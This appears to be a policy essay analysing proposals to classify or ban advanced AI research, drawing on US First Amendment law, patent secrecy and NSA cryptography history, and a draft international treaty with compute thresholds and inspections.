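In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) ask how American courts would treat two policies. The first would require companies to get government approval before training or releasing advanced models. The second would classify sensitive AI research, including research the government did not fund, and let scientists publish their findings once officials declassified them. Mark and Scher consider both policies sound but do not urge Congress to prioritize them.

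These proposals do not specify which research is sensitive. They describe it as discoveries that advance the creation of models, which would cover nearly any paper on efficiency. If Congress copied the Atomic Energy Act closely, new methods would be classified as soon as they were created. If it instead let agencies classify methods one at a time, others might read a method before an official noticed it.

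In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty that the United States and China would lead and try to extend to nearly every other country. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American rule of January 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

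The treaty also restricts research, because better methods would weaken these limits just as they would have weakened the American rule. If compute needs keep falling threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would need no approval in just over four years. Officials could keep lowering the thresholds, but Scher and colleagues warn that this would eventually require monitoring ordinary home computers, which may be impossible and which they think would be wrong even if it were possible.

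One proposal would restrict research on better AI chips, on methods for training outside monitored sites, and on methods that would significantly improve general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the compute it needs. An international body would classify this work as either prohibited or controlled, and scientists could do controlled research under monitoring.

| | Classification law | Draft treaty |
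|---|---|---|
| Where control starts | Wherever Congress or its chosen agencies draw the line | At research on general-purpose AI, however small the experiment |
| What triggers it | The information falls into a secret category | The expected effect on AI capability, compute or monitoring |
| Who decides | Agencies that Congress empowers | An international research division with a representative from each member country |
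| How governments enforce it | Criminal penalties, and court orders against publication | National penalties, interviews, resident auditors and inspections; sanctions or stronger action against countries that break the rules |

The treaty would restrict more scientific activity than the Atomic Energy Act did. It would forbid member countries to assist prohibited research in any way, including by teaching or publishing. Each country would also run a secure channel for people who came across a restricted result by accident.

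Scher and colleagues exempt and encourage work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, unless it advances general capabilities. The exemption would spare most researchers, but it would also have exempted the Transformer, because the design looked like an advance in translation in 2017. They cite the Transformer as the kind of advance they fear, and the estimate they use equates it to about two years of ordinary progress.

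### Why American courts might block a classification law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and Mark and Scher expect it to be the main obstacle to classifying research. Their argument has four steps:

1. Courts have long protected academic work as speech. People write training methods for other people to read, whether as papers or as code, so the protection probably covers them. Research inside a company may get less.
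2. Classifying a private author's paper does not stop its publication. The Pentagon Papers were already classified in 1971, and the government still had to ask a court to stop the newspapers.
3. A court order of that kind is a "classic" prior restraint, and courts presume that it is unconstitutional.
4. The government can overcome the presumption only by showing that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

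A paper on cheaper training would probably fail this test. Its readers would have to assemble chips and data, train a model, and then misuse it or lose control of it, so the harm would be neither direct nor immediate. Judge Warren stretched the word "immediate" in the Progressive case, but everybody knew the effects of the weapon in that case. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated destruction by AI on that scale. Even strong evidence that one model was dangerous would not settle whether to classify an efficient training method, because the method improves harmless models too.

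The government could more easily restrict models. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach peaceful skills, such as conflict resolution, to designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think similar reasoning could support a licensing system for AI models. Such a system would still need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify each refusal.

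#### What Bernstein settled

The main case on whether computer code is speech began when Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project. Export rules required him to get a licence before publishing it, which he argued was a prior restraint. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that his code was speech. In 1999 the federal appeals court for the western states also sided with him, at least for source code, the version that programmers read. Mark and Scher read the decision as not protecting object code, the version written for machines.

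The ruling does not bind other courts, and the dispute ended before the Supreme Court could hear it. The case concerned an academic who used code to explain an idea to colleagues, so it offers little guidance on a company's private training software. Later courts have accepted that code can express ideas but have let the government regulate what code does, upholding restrictions on programs that give trading advice, simulate nuclear reactions or help people make guns.

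Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not model weights, which are trillions of numbers that people don't read. If they are right, efficiency research would be among the hardest parts of AI for the American government to restrict. A paper that explains a method in words would be even harder to restrict than a program, because it does nothing until someone acts on it.

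#### A new statute, and a slow one

Congress would also have to pass a law to keep private research secret. The executive order on classified information does not cover private research, and in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. In 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, but Mark and Scher point out that this law exists to secure supplies for defence, and they think it would be a weak basis for keeping research secret.

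The agency would then need to write rules. For an important rule, White House officials can take up to 90 days to review a draft, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90 days. Together these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. If compute needs keep halving every 8.4 months, a rule that defined restricted methods by a fixed amount of compute could be off by nearly a factor of two on the day it took effect.

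Congress could exempt the agency from these steps, as Mark and Scher recommend, and some rules on military and foreign affairs already don't require public comment. But comments would also be researchers' main chance to show that a definition covered harmless work, and a court would look for the same fault.

### Patent secrecy and the review of cryptography papers

American officials have also restricted private ideas without a law like the Atomic Energy Act. The House Committee on Government Operations examined two of the methods they used in a 1980 report.

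Patent secrecy orders, like the one that blocked Keith Brueckner's fusion patent, are issued under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Patent examiners pick out applications that might affect national security and show them to defence agencies. If the head of an agency thinks disclosure would be harmful, the Patent Office must issue an order. An inventor who disobeys it can go to prison for up to two years.

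In the 1979 fiscal year, the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 of them to defence agencies and issued 243 new secrecy orders. Of the applications placed under those orders, 200 already carried classification markings, mostly because the government or its contractors had filed them. The other 43 orders, about one for every 2,500 applications received, covered unmarked ones. Officials can evidently screen a very large number of technical documents and restrict few of them.

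The figures do not show whether the secrecy orders restricted the right inventions. The committee found that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified. A national emergency that President Truman declared in 1950 let old orders continue without annual review until March 1979, and the agencies then renewed 3,300 of them. Inventors could claim compensation, but had filed only 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders. David Pelton Moore, an inventor, testified that a secrecy order in 1956 had ended a mining union's interest in financing his explosive. The order lasted a year, and nobody ever told him which agency had asked for it.

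In April 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order covering a device that protected computers from intruders. The National Security Agency (NSA) had requested the order, which was lifted in June after heavy press coverage. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, admitted that the order had been a mistake because the material was already in print. He also said that Davida would not have faced an order if he had simply published in a journal. Patent secrecy orders would likewise not reach an AI researcher who posts a paper online and never applies for a patent.

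In 1978 NSA director Inman indicated that the agency would like authority over cryptography like the Atomic Energy Commission's authority over nuclear data. The committee found no law that made private work on codes born classified. The NSA instead opened talks with academics, and a study group under the American Council on Education considered a voluntary system in which researchers would send the agency their papers before publishing them. The group endorsed the idea in 1981, though Davida dissented.

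Informal review was already happening. Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, told the committee that NSA officials had caused three articles to be withheld in three years. One was his own 100-page paper on how Polish mathematicians had broken a German cipher machine before the Second World War. He sent it to the NSA and asked the agency to request any deletions within about two weeks. About three months later, the agency asked him not to publish it at all, because "it would hurt us". Deavours was willing to cooperate but wanted a decent reason. He had no one to appeal to, because the decision not to publish was formally his own.

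Funding gave officials another way to restrict research. In August 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a leading researcher on codes, that it would not pay for parts of his project that the NSA wanted to fund itself. Adleman worried that he would lose the money if the agency tried to classify his results and he refused. A government that pays for AI research at universities could apply the same pressure without passing a law.

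The committee also published a 1978 opinion by Justice Department lawyers, which Inman disputed. The lawyers thought the export rules of the time were unconstitutional where they required a licence to share privately developed ideas about cryptography. But they believed compulsory review before publication might be lawful with proper procedural safeguards and "precisely drawn guidelines". This is better support for reviewing AI papers than anything in the Progressive case. But precise guidelines would be harder to write for AI, because cryptography is a fairly narrow subject, while a large share of machine-learning papers report some gain in efficiency.

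### How countries could check a research ban

Under a treaty banning some AI research, each country would want evidence that the others had stopped it. Scher's 2026 paper on verification lists 28 ways to get that evidence but does not specify which research to ban.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers; intelligence gathering; interviews; international search warrants |
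| Organisations known to be capable of banned work | 12 | Resident auditors; AI that checks research code; review of plans and papers |
| Chips whose location is known | 5 | Checking large training runs for unfamiliar methods; monitoring what AI systems are asked to do |
| The spread of dangerous knowledge and models | 3 | Stopping the development or spread of AI that can do AI research; securing existing methods |

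Under staged review, a laboratory would register its research plan, and reviewers would check it for banned work. Before publishing, the laboratory would submit its results, and the reviewers would clear them or hold them back. This would catch honest mistakes and make it harder for anyone who skipped a step to excuse it, but it would do little against a laboratory that never registered.

The draft treaty's inspections are meant for laboratories of that kind. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a formal demand. Officials could meanwhile watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. They might catch people moving chips but not deleting files. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

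Every inspection would also need a consensus of the treaty's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own laboratories. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a country cannot refuse a short-notice inspection requested by another member, but no member has ever requested one.

#### Small experiments and scarce experts

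Small experiments would be the hardest to police, because inspectors have no reliable way to find a cluster of eight H100 chips, which was enough for many of the methods in Barnett's study. The draft treaty would allow up to 16 such chips outside monitored sites, so it relies on watching people as well as machines. The proposal estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The total is several times the number of Americans who had clearances for centrifuge secrets in 1967, but a government could plausibly keep track of that many people. The count rises to about 70,000 if it includes everyone who attends the main AI conferences.

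Scher expects a criminal ban to discourage most people, cutting effort on advanced AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Scher calls this informal estimate speculative, and it assumes that governments would enforce the ban convincingly. The remaining researchers might include the most determined, so progress could fall proportionally less than the number of researchers.

A hidden group that found a better method would still need many chips to get its full benefit. Inspectors who reviewed the code of every large training run could look for techniques that nobody had published before the ban. Scher ranks this among the most valuable checks. Code review would stop the group from using its discovery on any monitored machine, though it would not expose the small experiment that led to the discovery.

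#### AI systems that do the research

AI systems may soon do much of the research, which would help the inspectors in some ways and hurt them in others. People with the right skills are rare, and their colleagues may report them. An AI system can be copied easily, and a small one can run on a home computer. Once such systems were good enough, a secret project would need chips but hardly any experts, so interviews and whistleblowers would matter less.

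An AI system has no legal right to privacy. Governments could monitor everything it wrote, or allow chips to run only approved models, and courts would object less than to similar surveillance of scientists. But these checks work only on chips that inspectors know about. Software that limits what a device may run also has a poor record, as film and music companies found when they tried to stop copying.

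A milder proposal would require companies to disclose their use of AI in research without restricting it. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October on a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation. Oversight would start inside the company, when it used AI to develop new models, and the company would have to tell the federal government how it did so. Officials would learn how fast research was becoming automated, and scientists could continue to publish.

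### Objections from scientists, civil libertarians and competitors

Scientists object that a restriction on one dangerous subject spreads to related ones. Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this complaint in 1980 when the NSA tried to take over part of Adleman's funding. Adleman was studying what makes a computation hard or easy, and Rivest thought officials were defining cryptography so broadly that they were interfering with basic computer science.

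Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that AI improves through both computing power and better methods, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. This argument is good for someone who wants all progress towards superintelligence to stop. It is much weaker for a government that only wants to stay ahead of a rival, because such a government can gain from openness at home and does not need to stop its own scientists. Scher and colleagues hope a research ban would do little damage outside AI, but concede that it may have to be fairly broad within the field.

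Civil libertarians have reason to worry about enforcement, because governments would interview scientists, track their employment and place auditors in their workplaces. In 1980 the House committee thought even the NSA's efforts to restrict private work on codes raised "enormous questions of constitutional validity". Scher's verification paper warns that governments could misuse some of the mechanisms it describes for political repression.

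The treaty's defenders reply that the alternative is worse, because if one company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps ten people or fewer would control the most powerful technology in history. Narrow powers, public reporting and joint control by several countries could limit abuse of the treaty. This reply depends on how likely superintelligence is without the treaty, and on whether the treaty would stop it. Joint control also offers little protection to a scientist whom both main partners find inconvenient.

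Competitors fear that secrecy would favour large companies. Techdirt reported this complaint about the government's secret tests of new models, which have left smaller start-ups guessing at the criteria. Semafor compared the secrecy unfavourably with the open rules for approving medicines and cars, but suggested that the government has no settled method to disclose yet. A classification law could favour large companies even more, because a company with cleared staff and secure buildings could go on using a secret method, while a start-up might not be allowed to learn that it existed.

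Mark and Scher reply that classification would also keep valuable methods from foreign rivals and so strengthen American industry as a whole. That could be true even if classification hurt start-ups, but it is less convincing for methods that rivals can find independently within months. The treaty would be harsher on large companies than classification would, since they too would have to stop improving their models. But they could keep selling the ones they had, and no newcomer could train a better one.

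### Whether chips are AI's fissile material

All of these proposals draw on nuclear history, and critics object that the comparison fails at its most important point. A country that knows how to build a bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is scarce, hard to make and physically detectable. Secrecy about nuclear methods worked alongside controls on that material, whereas AI methods and finished models are both information.

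Mark and Scher reply that chips are like fissile material and algorithms are like nuclear science. The supply of chips supports their comparison, since Nvidia designs most AI chips, one Taiwanese company makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company builds the machines needed to produce them. Scher and colleagues compare the data-centre monitoring they propose with the international inspections that allow countries to run nuclear reactors. They acknowledge that China is developing its own supply chain.

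The comparison between chips and fissile material is weaker for the amount needed. A bomb requires a certain quantity of fissile material no matter how cheaply a country enriches it, but the number of chips needed for a given AI capability is not fixed, as DeepSeek's training run suggests. A finished model can also be copied, and it needs far fewer chips to run than to train. Mark and Scher accept that the physical barriers to building AI are much lower than those to building nuclear weapons.

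This difference is why the treaty would control methods as well as chips. But the two controls depend on each other. Inspectors cannot find every small experiment, and a single successful one could weaken the limits on chips. If a hidden laboratory found a method that cut the compute needed tenfold, the 16 chips that the treaty leaves unmonitored could do the work of 160.
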